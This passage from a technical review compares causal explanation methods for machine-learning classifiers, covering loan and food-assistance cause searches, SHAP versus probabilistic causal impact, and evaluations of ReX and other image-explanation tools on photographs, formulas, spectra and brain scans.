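The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or". Each U is a background factor that reverses the result of the rule if U is 1 and has no effect if U is 0. The table shows an applicant with U₂ = 1, U₃ = 0 and U₄ = 1. Cashflow = 1 means that the cash flow is negative.

| | Income | Expenses | Cashflow | Exposure | Guarantor | Risk |
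|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | high (0.66) |
| Expenses ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | low (0.41) |
| Cashflow ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | high |
| Cashflow ← 0, with Exposure held at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | low |

High expenses are a cause by the but-for test. Negative cash flow is also an actual cause, but only when exposure is held at its actual value. An actual cause explains the classification, but it may not be worth changing. Telling this applicant to fix the cash flow would be poor advice, because according to the equations that would create unsecured exposure and leave the risk high.

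A second applicant has a low income, high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but no negative cash flow. If we treat the inputs as independent, the high-risk label has three causes, each a pair: income and expenses, income and exposure, and expenses and exposure. With the causal model, income alone is a cause, because raising it also ends the high expenses. The two pairs that include income are no longer minimal, so the only other cause is the pair of expenses and exposure.

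### Searching groups of contingencies

To find every cause, a program has to try each variable in three roles. The variable can be part of the candidate cause and take a new value, be held at its actual value, or follow its own equation. With n variables there are up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 variables.

Strobel and colleagues' program, CausExBaB, avoids testing them one at a time:

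1. Take the candidate causes in order of size, skipping any that contain a cause already found.
2. Leave the role of every other variable undecided, so that each has a range of possible values.
3. Pass these ranges through the equations and the network to get a lower and an upper bound on the risk score.
4. If the whole range is at or above 0.5, no contingency in this group works, so discard the group. If the whole range is below 0.5, the candidate is a cause.
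5. If the range includes scores on both sides of 0.5, pick an undecided variable and split the group in two, with the variable held in one half and following its equation in the other. Repeat from step 3.

For the first applicant's income, the initial range was 0.08 to 1.00. After splits on cash flow and expenses, the ranges for all four groups were at or above 0.5, so the program could rule out income without testing all 16 contingencies. The bounds may be wider than the true range, but they never exclude a possible score. Wide bounds therefore slow the program without causing errors, and it finds all the minimal causes, each with a smallest contingency.

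On randomly generated causal models, the new program finished every run with up to 28 variables within the 180-second limit. Its median time at 28 variables was 34.5 seconds. A third of its runs timed out at 30 variables, and all did at 34. Exhaustive search took a median of 92 seconds at 20 variables, compared with 5.8 seconds for the new program, and never finished at 22. Woydt and colleagues' exact method, which works backward from the outcome through the equations of a causal model, is practical up to about 15 variables.

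Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7% found several minimal causes, 13.0% found one and 18.3% found none. A tool that reports a single cause would therefore usually omit others. But a full list may be hard to use, since about 40% of the causes contained more than eight variables. These figures come from random equations and small networks trained to imitate random ones, so they are weak evidence of how many causes a typical real decision has.

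Strobel and colleagues also ran the program with all links between the inputs removed. It then reported 59% more causes, which were 20% larger on average, but found only a third of the true minimal causes. About three quarters of the causes it reported would still change the prediction in the full model but were no longer minimal.

### Food assistance

Strobel and colleagues' case study concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance program in the United States. Officials review a small sample of cases for errors, and a network could help choose which ones. The researchers trained one on government data to predict whether a review would find an error. Each household had 20 yes-or-no features, ten taken from the records and ten that followed from those under the program's regulations. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" follows from "has an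 elderly member" and "has a disabled member".

The households that the network flagged in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles, and the researchers explained all 11. The median number of causes per profile was 23 with the causal model and 50 with independent features. Of the 1,118 causes that the independent version reported across all profiles, Strobel and colleagues classify 167 (14.9%) as spurious, because the prediction no longer changed once they recalculated the features that depend on others.

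That check is a but-for test without contingencies. All 167 sets still pass AC2 if we hold the remaining features at their actual values, so each contains an actual cause. Negative cash flow in the loan example would fail the but-for test, although the program correctly reports it as a cause. The 14.9% is better read as the share of reported changes that would not work for a real household.

The causal model does not exclude impossible households either. The search may hold "has an elderly or disabled member" at "yes" as part of a contingency while changing both of the features that feature is derived from to "no". Strobel and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a reported cause may be a derived feature such as "eligible", which no caseworker could change directly. Their model also leaves out deductions, state waivers and special cases. The network was only slightly more accurate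 (62.8%) than always guessing "no error" (60.3%). Its low accuracy doesn't affect the comparison of search methods, but the 14.9% applies only to this network and causal model.

### Averaging over contingencies

Exact search becomes infeasible beyond a few dozen variables, and it requires equations that are deterministic once the context is fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues designed probabilistic causal impact for larger and partly random models. Their main example is the bank that checks the credit of men only and rejected Alice, a woman with bad credit. Her gender passes the test for an actual cause only if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check.

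SHAP divides the responsibility equally between Alice's sex and her credit. If half of applicants are women, half have bad credit, and sex and credit are independent, a quarter of applicants get a loan. Learning that an applicant is a woman lowers the chance to 0, and so does learning that the applicant has bad credit. Each fact therefore gets half of the drop from 1/4 to 0. The calculation compares Alice with the average applicant and does not depend on whether the bank looked at her credit.

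Some versions of SHAP can credit an input that the predictor does not use. Urbaniak and colleagues describe a signal X that passes with some noise to M and then to Y. The best predictor of X from M and Y uses only M. But a version of SHAP that fills in missing inputs using correlations between inputs gives Y 0.14 of the total credit of 0.36, because Y is informative about X when M is unknown.

For an outcome with two values, probabilistic causal impact works as follows:

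1. Draw the background factors at random.
2. Draw a set of factors to change and a set of other variables to hold at their actual values.
3. Run the model once with the chosen factors at their actual values and once with alternative values.
4. Count 1 if the actual outcome occurs in the first run but not in the second, and 0 otherwise.

A factor's score is the average count over all draws, with 0 for any draw that does not change that factor. The 2015 definition asks whether at least one contingency reveals a dependence, whereas this score measures how often a randomly drawn one does. In Alice's case there are six equally likely draws:

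| What changes | Failed check recalculated | Failed check held at "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | rejected | loan |
| Credit | rejected | rejected |
| Both | loan | loan |

Gender changes in four of the draws, and Alice gets the loan in three of those, so gender's score is 3/6 = 1/2. The score for credit is 2/6 = 1/3. If we never held the failed check fixed, both scores would be 1/3.

Credit's high score is odd, because the bank never looked at credit and it is not part of any actual cause. The score comes entirely from draws that also change gender. If we changed one factor at a time, credit would score 0 and gender 1/4. Urbaniak and colleagues want a preempted cause to keep some responsibility, depending on how likely the preemption was to fail, but here the preemption could not fail. They prove that a score is positive exactly for actual causes, but only under conditions that this way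 of drawing factors evidently does not meet.

In the random version of the example, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and occasionally makes exceptions to its decisions. Changing Alice's gender would give her a 4.5% chance of a loan, and changing her credit would give her an 18% chance. SHAP also ranks credit higher, by 0.174 to 0.107, but probabilistic causal impact ranks gender higher, by 0.263 to 0.199. (These printed scores multiply twice by the 2/3 chance of drawing a factor. The paper's own definition gives 0.394 and 0.298, in the same order.) Gender better explains why the bank rejected Alice, but if she is thinking of improving her credit, she needs to know the 18% figure.

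### What sampling gains and misses

In Urbaniak and colleagues' benchmark, exact search could handle up to about 17 variables within a one-hour limit. Sampling could handle between 73 and 145, depending on the settings. It identified the right causes more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables (or 89, according to another passage of the paper).

The method applies to numerical outcomes as well as labels. In a simulated epidemic with a lockdown and a mask policy, but-for tests could not separate the two policies' contributions to the size of the peak. Probabilistic causal impact assigned the lockdown about twice as much responsibility as the masks, and ranked it first in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics. Urbaniak and colleagues also ran it on a commercial property-valuation model, where it spread responsibility over more variables than SHAP did. Nobody knows the correct answer for that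 model, so this shows only that the calculation is feasible.

Sampling can miss a cause. Suppose a dependence appears only when ten particular variables are all held fixed, and each draw holds each variable with probability 1/2. Then about one draw in 1,024 reveals the dependence, and 1,000 draws miss it 38% of the time. Even when a draw finds it, the score is so small that it looks like noise. Urbaniak and colleagues accept that in the worst case, finding such a dependence by sampling can take as much computation as trying every contingency. Their benchmark is easier in this respect, because a contingency that reveals a dependence still reveals it when more variables are held fixed. Small contingencies are therefore enough.

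### Where the causal model comes from

All of these methods need someone to supply the causal model. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of it, while admitting that complete causal models are "notoriously hard to come by". Strobel et al. and Woydt et al. take it as given. The model can come from regulations, as it did for food assistance, but no regulation determines how a person's expenses change after a raise.

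Data cannot settle the matter either. In the loan example, suppose 90% of people with high incomes and 10% of people with low incomes have high expenses. Strobel and colleagues' equation fits this if U₃ is 1 for 10% of people, whose expenses are always the opposite of what their income would suggest. The data fit equally well with a model in which 10% of people have high expenses whatever they earn, 10% have low expenses whatever they earn, and the remaining 80% have expenses that match their income.

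The two models disagree about the second applicant, who has a low income and high expenses. Under Strobel and colleagues' equation, a raise would end the high expenses and bring the risk below 0.5, so income is a cause by itself. The equation also implies, less plausibly, that the raise would give the applicant a negative cash flow. Under the other model, this applicant spends heavily at any income. Expenses and risk would both stay high after a raise, so income is not a cause by itself.

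Urbaniak and colleagues handle this kind of uncertainty by averaging over the models that fit the data, weighting each by its probability. But records of income and expenses are equally likely under both of these models, so such data cannot change their relative weight. The score for income would then depend on how plausible the analyst found each model before seeing any records.

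## What have experiments with causal explanations found?

Most experiments with causal explanations have used images, which don't require a model of how the inputs affect one another. In June 2026, Chockler and colleagues published a comparison of ReX with eight other tools. The networks were ResNet50, a vision transformer and a large ConvNeXt. The photographs came from ImageNet, PASCAL VOC, ECSSD and "Photobombing", a set the team made by placing black patches on ImageNet photographs without changing the network's label.

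Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE were among the eight methods. KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP estimate Shapley values. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradients as the image gradually replaces a blank one, and NoiseTunnel does this for several noisy copies of the image. LRP traces the label's score back through the layers, and the version tested ran only on ResNet50. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photograph that was enough to reproduce the original label.

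| Tool | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| NoiseTunnel | 18.5% | 39.0% | 11.2% |
| LRP | 27.5% | – | – |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX found the smallest sufficient regions on average in all twelve combinations of network and image collection. But ReX is designed to find small regions, and the other tools don't look for sufficient regions, so Chockler and colleagues applied ReX's final step to the other tools' rankings to get regions from them. They ran every tool with default settings. The result shows that fewer top-ranked pixels are enough to produce the label with ReX's ranking than with the others. It doesn't show that the other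 rankings are worse at what they were designed to measure.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two other measures along with RISE in 2018. An insertion curve plots the network's confidence in the original label as pixels are revealed in order of rank, starting from a blank image. If the top-ranked pixels contain the evidence for the label, confidence rises early and the area under the curve is large. A deletion curve plots the same confidence as pixels are masked in the same order, starting from the full image. A small area under this curve is supposed to be better, because it means that confidence fell early.

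Chockler and colleagues divide both areas by the network's confidence in the full image. An insertion score can then exceed 1, because the network's confidence is sometimes higher for part of an image than for the whole, as with the ladybug.

On ImageNet with ResNet50, ReX had an insertion score of 1.11, ahead of Grad-CAM (1.01), LIME (0.99) and RISE (0.89). ReX had the best score in seven of the twelve combinations of model and image collection. LIME had the best score in the other five, which were all four collections with the vision transformer and the patched photographs with ConvNeXt.

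ReX did much worse on deletion, scoring 0.34 on ImageNet with ResNet50, compared with 0.10 for GradientSHAP. Chockler and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading when an image has several explanations. In one of their photographs, of a starfish, four separate regions are each enough for the label. ReX's map scored 0.97 for insertion but 0.32 for deletion, because the label survives until all four regions are damaged. For a photograph of a bison with a single important region, the deletion score was only 0.10. In the toy image, too, masking any one region leaves the label "cat".

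This explains why deletion scores differ between images, but not why they differ between tools, since all the tools worked on the same images. Chockler and colleagues add that a ranking gets a low deletion score only if it breaks up the remaining explanations early, much as random deletion would. Their figures for KernelSHAP support this. Its insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet with ResNet50 were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. A random ranking would also give equal scores on average, because revealing a random half of the pixels produces the same kind of image as masking a random half. Yet KernelSHAP's deletion score was better than ReX's 0.34 and Grad-CAM's 0.41. The deletion score is therefore a poor test of quality on its own, because a nearly random ranking can score better than both of these tools.

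The deletion scores are still informative about necessity. GradientSHAP's score of 0.10 is well below the apparent random level, so masking its top-ranked pixels does tend to lower the network's confidence. With ReX, more pixels can be masked in ranked order before confidence falls than when pixels are masked at random. Its map is therefore useful for finding pixels that are enough for the label, but not for finding those that must be removed to change it.

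### Overlap with people's outlines

PASCAL VOC and ECSSD include outlines that people drew around the objects. With ResNet50 on VOC, on average 64% of ReX's region lay inside the outline, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and 30% for LIME. But on ECSSD, ReX reached 62%, behind Grad-CAM at 67% and LIME at 65%. ReX did not lead on ECSSD with either of the other networks. It is unclear why its advantage on VOC disappears there.

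Chockler and colleagues point out that ReX's regions are smaller, so fewer of their pixels lie outside the outline even when the percentage is similar. Judging by the averages for ResNet50 on ECSSD, about 1.6% of the image was in ReX's region but outside the outline, compared with 2.8% for Grad-CAM.

For the patched photographs, the researchers measured how much of each region lay outside the black patch. With ResNet50, ReX scored 97% and most of the other tools scored between 85% and 91%. KernelSHAP, whose ranking was nearly random, scored 92%. This suggests that the patches covered about 8% of the image, and that most of the tools selected patch pixels slightly more often than chance would.

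### Several explanations for one image

The four starfish regions are not unusual. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes MultEx, the search with spotlights (movable circles) that is now part of ReX.

An image can in principle have a very large number of explanations. Suppose a classifier returns "green" if at least half of the pixels are green, and the image is entirely green. Any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient region. An image of 4 pixels has 6 of these halves, and an image of 20 pixels has 184,756. No classifier can have more explanations than this for an image of the same size, because one explanation cannot contain another.

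MultEx therefore looks for at most ten explanations, and in the experiments they could not overlap. The table gives the share of about 3,900 ImageNet photographs for which MultEx found more than one explanation.

| Network | More than one explanation | More than one with at least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% |
| Vision transformer | 31% | 5% |
| ConvNeXt | 98% | 13% |

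These are minimum figures, since the search can miss explanations. They also depend on region size, because the vision transformer needs larger regions and fewer of those fit into a photograph without overlapping. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening conclude that ResNet50 and ConvNeXt reach decisions in similar ways and the transformer differently. But ConvNeXt is closer to the transformer in the right-hand column, where each region must preserve most of the confidence, which suggests another grouping. ConvNeXt often needs few pixels to choose a label but many more to assign it high confidence.

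Multiple explanations can reveal a classifier error that one explanation alone would not show. ResNet50 labeled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and two of the regions that MultEx found included part of the racket. A third region showed only part of the player's shorts but was also enough for the label, with a confidence of 0.25 compared with about 0.23 for the other two.

SAG, which Vivswan Shitole and colleagues published in 2021, also finds several explanations. It divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and accepts any combination of squares that keeps a chosen share of the original confidence, 90% by default. According to Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, people in the 2021 paper's user study valued having several explanations, which gave them more confidence in the classification and more insight into it. Greater confidence is not always desirable, though, since the region with the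 shorts ought to reduce it.

The share of SAG's regions that receive the original label depends on SAG's confidence threshold. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, it was 2% with the threshold close to zero and 94% with the default threshold. In one case with the near-zero threshold, the original label ranked 831st of the network's 1,000 labels. At the 90% level, MultEx found several explanations for 48% of the ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, compared with 30% for SAG. MultEx did so for fewer photographs than SAG with the transformer (5% against 10%) and ConvNeXt (13% against 28%). MultEx's regions were smaller, averaging about 8% of the image compared with 14% for SAG's.

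### Do different networks need the same pixels?

Networks that agree on a label often have different sufficient regions. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake took the most accurate network from each of five families and compared regions on ImageNet photographs that all five labeled correctly. The average Dice score, which measures overlap, ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. The lowest was between EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, and an Inception network. For a photograph of a seashell, most of the networks' regions were around the top of the shell, but ResNet152's was elsewhere.

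These scores are lower than those Chanchal and colleagues found on ImageNet when they changed only the mask value. But a low score does not show that two networks rely on different evidence, because Kelly, Chanchal and Blake compared only the highest-ranked region for each network, and most images have several. If two networks both accepted the same four starfish regions but ReX ranked a different one first for each, their Dice score would be 0.

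The regions also differed in size. ConvNeXt and EVA networks needed the smallest, with EVA Giant needing only 5.4% of the image on average. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake suggest that large networks may be "myopic" or overfitted (too closely adapted to their training data). They also suggest that a small region may show that a network handles masked images well, which would be a strength. The regions' size alone cannot show which explanation is right.

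Transformers do not generally need larger regions than ResNets, although the one in the 2026 comparison needed five times as much of an ImageNet photograph as ResNet50. In this study, the average region covered between 10% and 16% of the image for the three ordinary vision transformers, and between 13% and 15% for the three ResNets.

A region by itself also does not show how a network interprets it. In one photograph of a room, ConvNeXt and EVA had very similar regions, but ConvNeXt labeled the image "television" and EVA labeled it "home theater". The best networks all misclassified a photograph of a grey fox as a hyena. Their regions were around the middle and rear of the body and left out the black-striped tail, which would help a person identify the fox.

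Because misclassified images had larger regions on average, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake propose treating a large region as a warning that the classification may be wrong. However, after allowing for differences between networks, the average region was larger by only 2.6% of the image when the image was misclassified, and the researchers accept that the practical value may be limited.

### Regions that people can't recognize

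A region covering a few percent of an image may contain nothing that a person would recognize, and Kelly, Chanchal and Blake leave open whether such a region is a good explanation for people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) had earlier measured this problem in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. They masked the pixels that mattered least to the network's predicted label until only 5% remained, or about 51 pixels of a 32 × 32 image.

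A ResNet20 classified 92.5% of the full test images correctly, and did equally well when all but a selected 5% of each image's pixels were masked. On average, it was more confident about the masked images. When the 5% was chosen at random, its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the images with only the selected pixels visible were right 19.2% of the time on average, compared with about 94% for people looking at whole images. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network classifies an image confidently from pixels that mean nothing to people.

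They then trained new networks on the 5% images alone. These networks were almost as accurate as ones trained on full photographs, even when a network of a different design had selected the pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that help classify new images from the same collection. The positions of the pixels may also explain part of this result. The first network's label determined which pixels were kept, so their positions could have revealed that label to the new network, whatever the pixels showed. Training on random pixels gave about 50% accuracy, which does not rule this out.

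The results for ImageNet were similar. Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of a photograph to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the borders. They traced the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were in the sky for a traffic light. New networks trained on 10% of the pixels were 71.4% accurate, compared with 77.5% for the original network on full images.

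These networks are now old, but the argument about them still matters for causal explanations. Carter and colleagues answer the complaint that such regions are unreadable by arguing that a faithful method should return nonsense if the network relies on it. A method that favors regions people find sensible might lead users to think the network works as intended when it does not. Chockler and colleagues agree that an explanation should reveal the information a network uses even if people don't find it intuitive.

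Chockler and colleagues also score explanations by their overlap with human outlines, which is hard to reconcile with that position. If a network recognizes pandas by bamboo, an accurate explanation should lie outside the panda's outline and get a low score. High overlap is good evidence that a tool's explanations are accurate only if we already know that the network uses the object.

The reply also assumes that a sufficient region shows what the network used in the original photograph. As the modified cat rules showed, a region can produce the label on a blank background and contribute nothing once the other pixels are visible. Carter and colleagues also found that sufficient pixels are often specific to one network. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% images with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, with the same design and training data but a different random start, classified them with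 25.8% accuracy. Combining several networks into one classifier made the sufficient regions larger, and Carter and colleagues think this is because the combination needs several of these separate signals at once.

Carter and colleagues also found that misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller sufficient regions than correctly classified ones, the opposite of Kelly, Chanchal and Blake's result. The two studies used different networks, images and masks, and Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while the later study required only the original label. Until someone separates the effects of these differences, neither a small nor a large region is a reliable sign of an error.

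### Tests where the answer is known

For a photograph, nobody knows the exact explanation that a tool should find. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues avoided this problem by testing B-ReX, their adaptation of ReX, on logical formulas. They generated ten random formulas for each size from three to ten variables and trained a neural network to predict each formula perfectly. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between each tool's scores and the exact degrees of responsibility for formulas with ten variables (lower is better). Monotonic formulas use only "and" and "or", while the others may also use "not" and "exclusive or".

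| Tool | Monotonic | Non-monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

B-ReX did better than DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and Saliency with less information, since those three tools need access to the network's internal calculations. But the test uses degrees of responsibility as the correct answer, and B-ReX approximates these while the other tools do not. For the toy image, the exact Shapley values of the tail, ears and whiskers are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, while their degrees of responsibility are equal. When each set is scaled to add up to 1, the divergence between them is 0.08 (using base-2 logarithms), even though both are correct. Some of the gap between B-ReX and the Shapley tools therefore comes from a different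 definition of importance.

A second test, taken from other researchers' earlier work, measures how often a tool's top-ranked variables are exactly the relevant ones, where a variable is relevant if it is decisive for the part of the formula it belongs to. On three simple formulas, B-ReX was right at least 98% of the time. On (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ⊕ x₄), where ⊕ means "exclusive or", it was right 64% of the time, behind Saliency (77%) and DeepLift (73%). On a ten-variable formula that alternated ⊕ with "and", it was right only 38% of the time, although the other tools did worse. The approximation is therefore weakest where one variable's effect reverses depending on another.

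Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *SpecReX*, used another kind of simulated data, Raman spectra. Raman spectroscopy shines a laser on a sample and measures how the scattered light shifts, which gives a curve whose peaks depend on the sample's chemistry. The researchers simulated curves in which only certain peaks distinguished the classes, trained networks on them, and checked whether their version of ReX found those peaks. This version masks a stretch of the curve by joining its two ends with a line and adding a little noise, because setting the stretch to zero would look like a fault in the detector.

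In the hardest set, each curve had 18 features, one of which identified the class. SpecReX's explanations contained an average of 1.1 peaks for one class and 10.7 for the other, while three versions of SHAP returned between 580 and 600 peaks. When two peaks identified the class, SpecReX returned 22.6 and 5.5 peaks for the two classes. In the examples shown, SpecReX highlighted the correct peaks. The SHAP maps often did too, but many smaller peaks surrounded the correct ones.

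Counting peaks measures how cluttered an explanation is, not whether it is correct, so a tool that always returned one wrong peak would score better than SpecReX on most of these tests. The intended answer may also differ from what the networks learned, since two of the three were only about 83% accurate. Blake and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and plan to continue with laboratory mixtures of known composition and then with real tissue.

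### Medical scans

For real scans, explanations can be compared with doctors' outlines, though these are a less certain standard. In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) used brain scans of 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of tumor. A radiologist had marked the tumors, and a network based on ResNet50 labeled each slice "tumor" or "no tumor". They explained the network's decisions only for the roughly 1,250 slices it correctly labeled "tumor". The table compares the regions each tool highlighted with the radiologist's outlines.

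| Tool | Average Dice score | Average number of separate areas |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 2.6 |

ReX also came first on a measure that Blake and colleagues designed for the study. This measure combines the Dice score with the distance between the two regions and the difference in their sizes. The researchers had not yet compared it with clinicians' judgments.

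The Dice score is an awkward test for a minimal region because it penalizes the region for leaving out part of the tumor. A region that lies entirely inside a tumor and covers a quarter of it scores 2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4. ReX's average of 0.42 is therefore compatible with regions that are in the right place but small by design. Such regions would still be incomplete for a doctor who needs to see the whole tumor.

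Some of the other tools' failures came from their settings. RISE hid only about a tenth of the image at a time, and 77% of its masked scans kept the label "tumor", so it had few label changes to use. Its random masks also left the front of the head almost uncovered, and it often highlighted that area. LIME first divided the image into patches with no anatomical meaning. Blake and colleagues used default settings, except for the number of masked images, because a doctor could not be expected to tune each tool. They acknowledge that tuning might improve the results and that they tested only one collection of scans.

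The regions ReX highlighted sometimes had straight edges where its square search box cut off the rest of the tumor. ReX also highlighted eyeballs in some scans, apparently because the network treated them as signs of a tumor. In those cases, the low overlap with the tumor is useful information about the network, even though it lowers ReX's score in the study.

The evidence for three-dimensional scans is more limited. Navaratnarajah and colleagues, whose explanations of a stroke detector's decisions moved when they changed the mask, illustrate their results with a single patient. The network classified this patient's scan as "stroke" with confidence 0.98, and the explanation lay at right angles to the marked damage.

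### Who has tested the explanations

Apart from Carter and colleagues' work and SAG, all the studies in this section come from one research group. David Kelly of King's College London is an author of all seven ReX studies, and Hana Chockler is an author of six. None of the seven reports an independent replication. Carter and colleagues, who worked at MIT and Amazon, did not test ReX, but they provide some outside support because they found small sufficient regions with a different search method.

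The seven studies also report no user studies of their own. Carter and colleagues' four participants tried to recognize masked images rather than use an explanation to judge a decision. A more direct experiment would give doctors a network's label with or without the region and record how often they noticed a wrong label. The existing comparisons show which tools return smaller regions or match outlines better, but they don't show which tools help people.

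These papers also report no tests on language models or on vision-language models, which take both images and text. The networks they test choose from a fixed list of labels, so it is easy to check whether the label stayed the same. A model that writes sentences can describe the same cat in many ways, so a test would first need a rule for deciding which answers count as the same.

The dependence on one group matters more for some findings than for others. ReX's code is public, and anyone with the same network can check whether a particular region produces its label. The comparisons between tools are less reliable because they also depend on which settings, measures and competing tools the developers chose.
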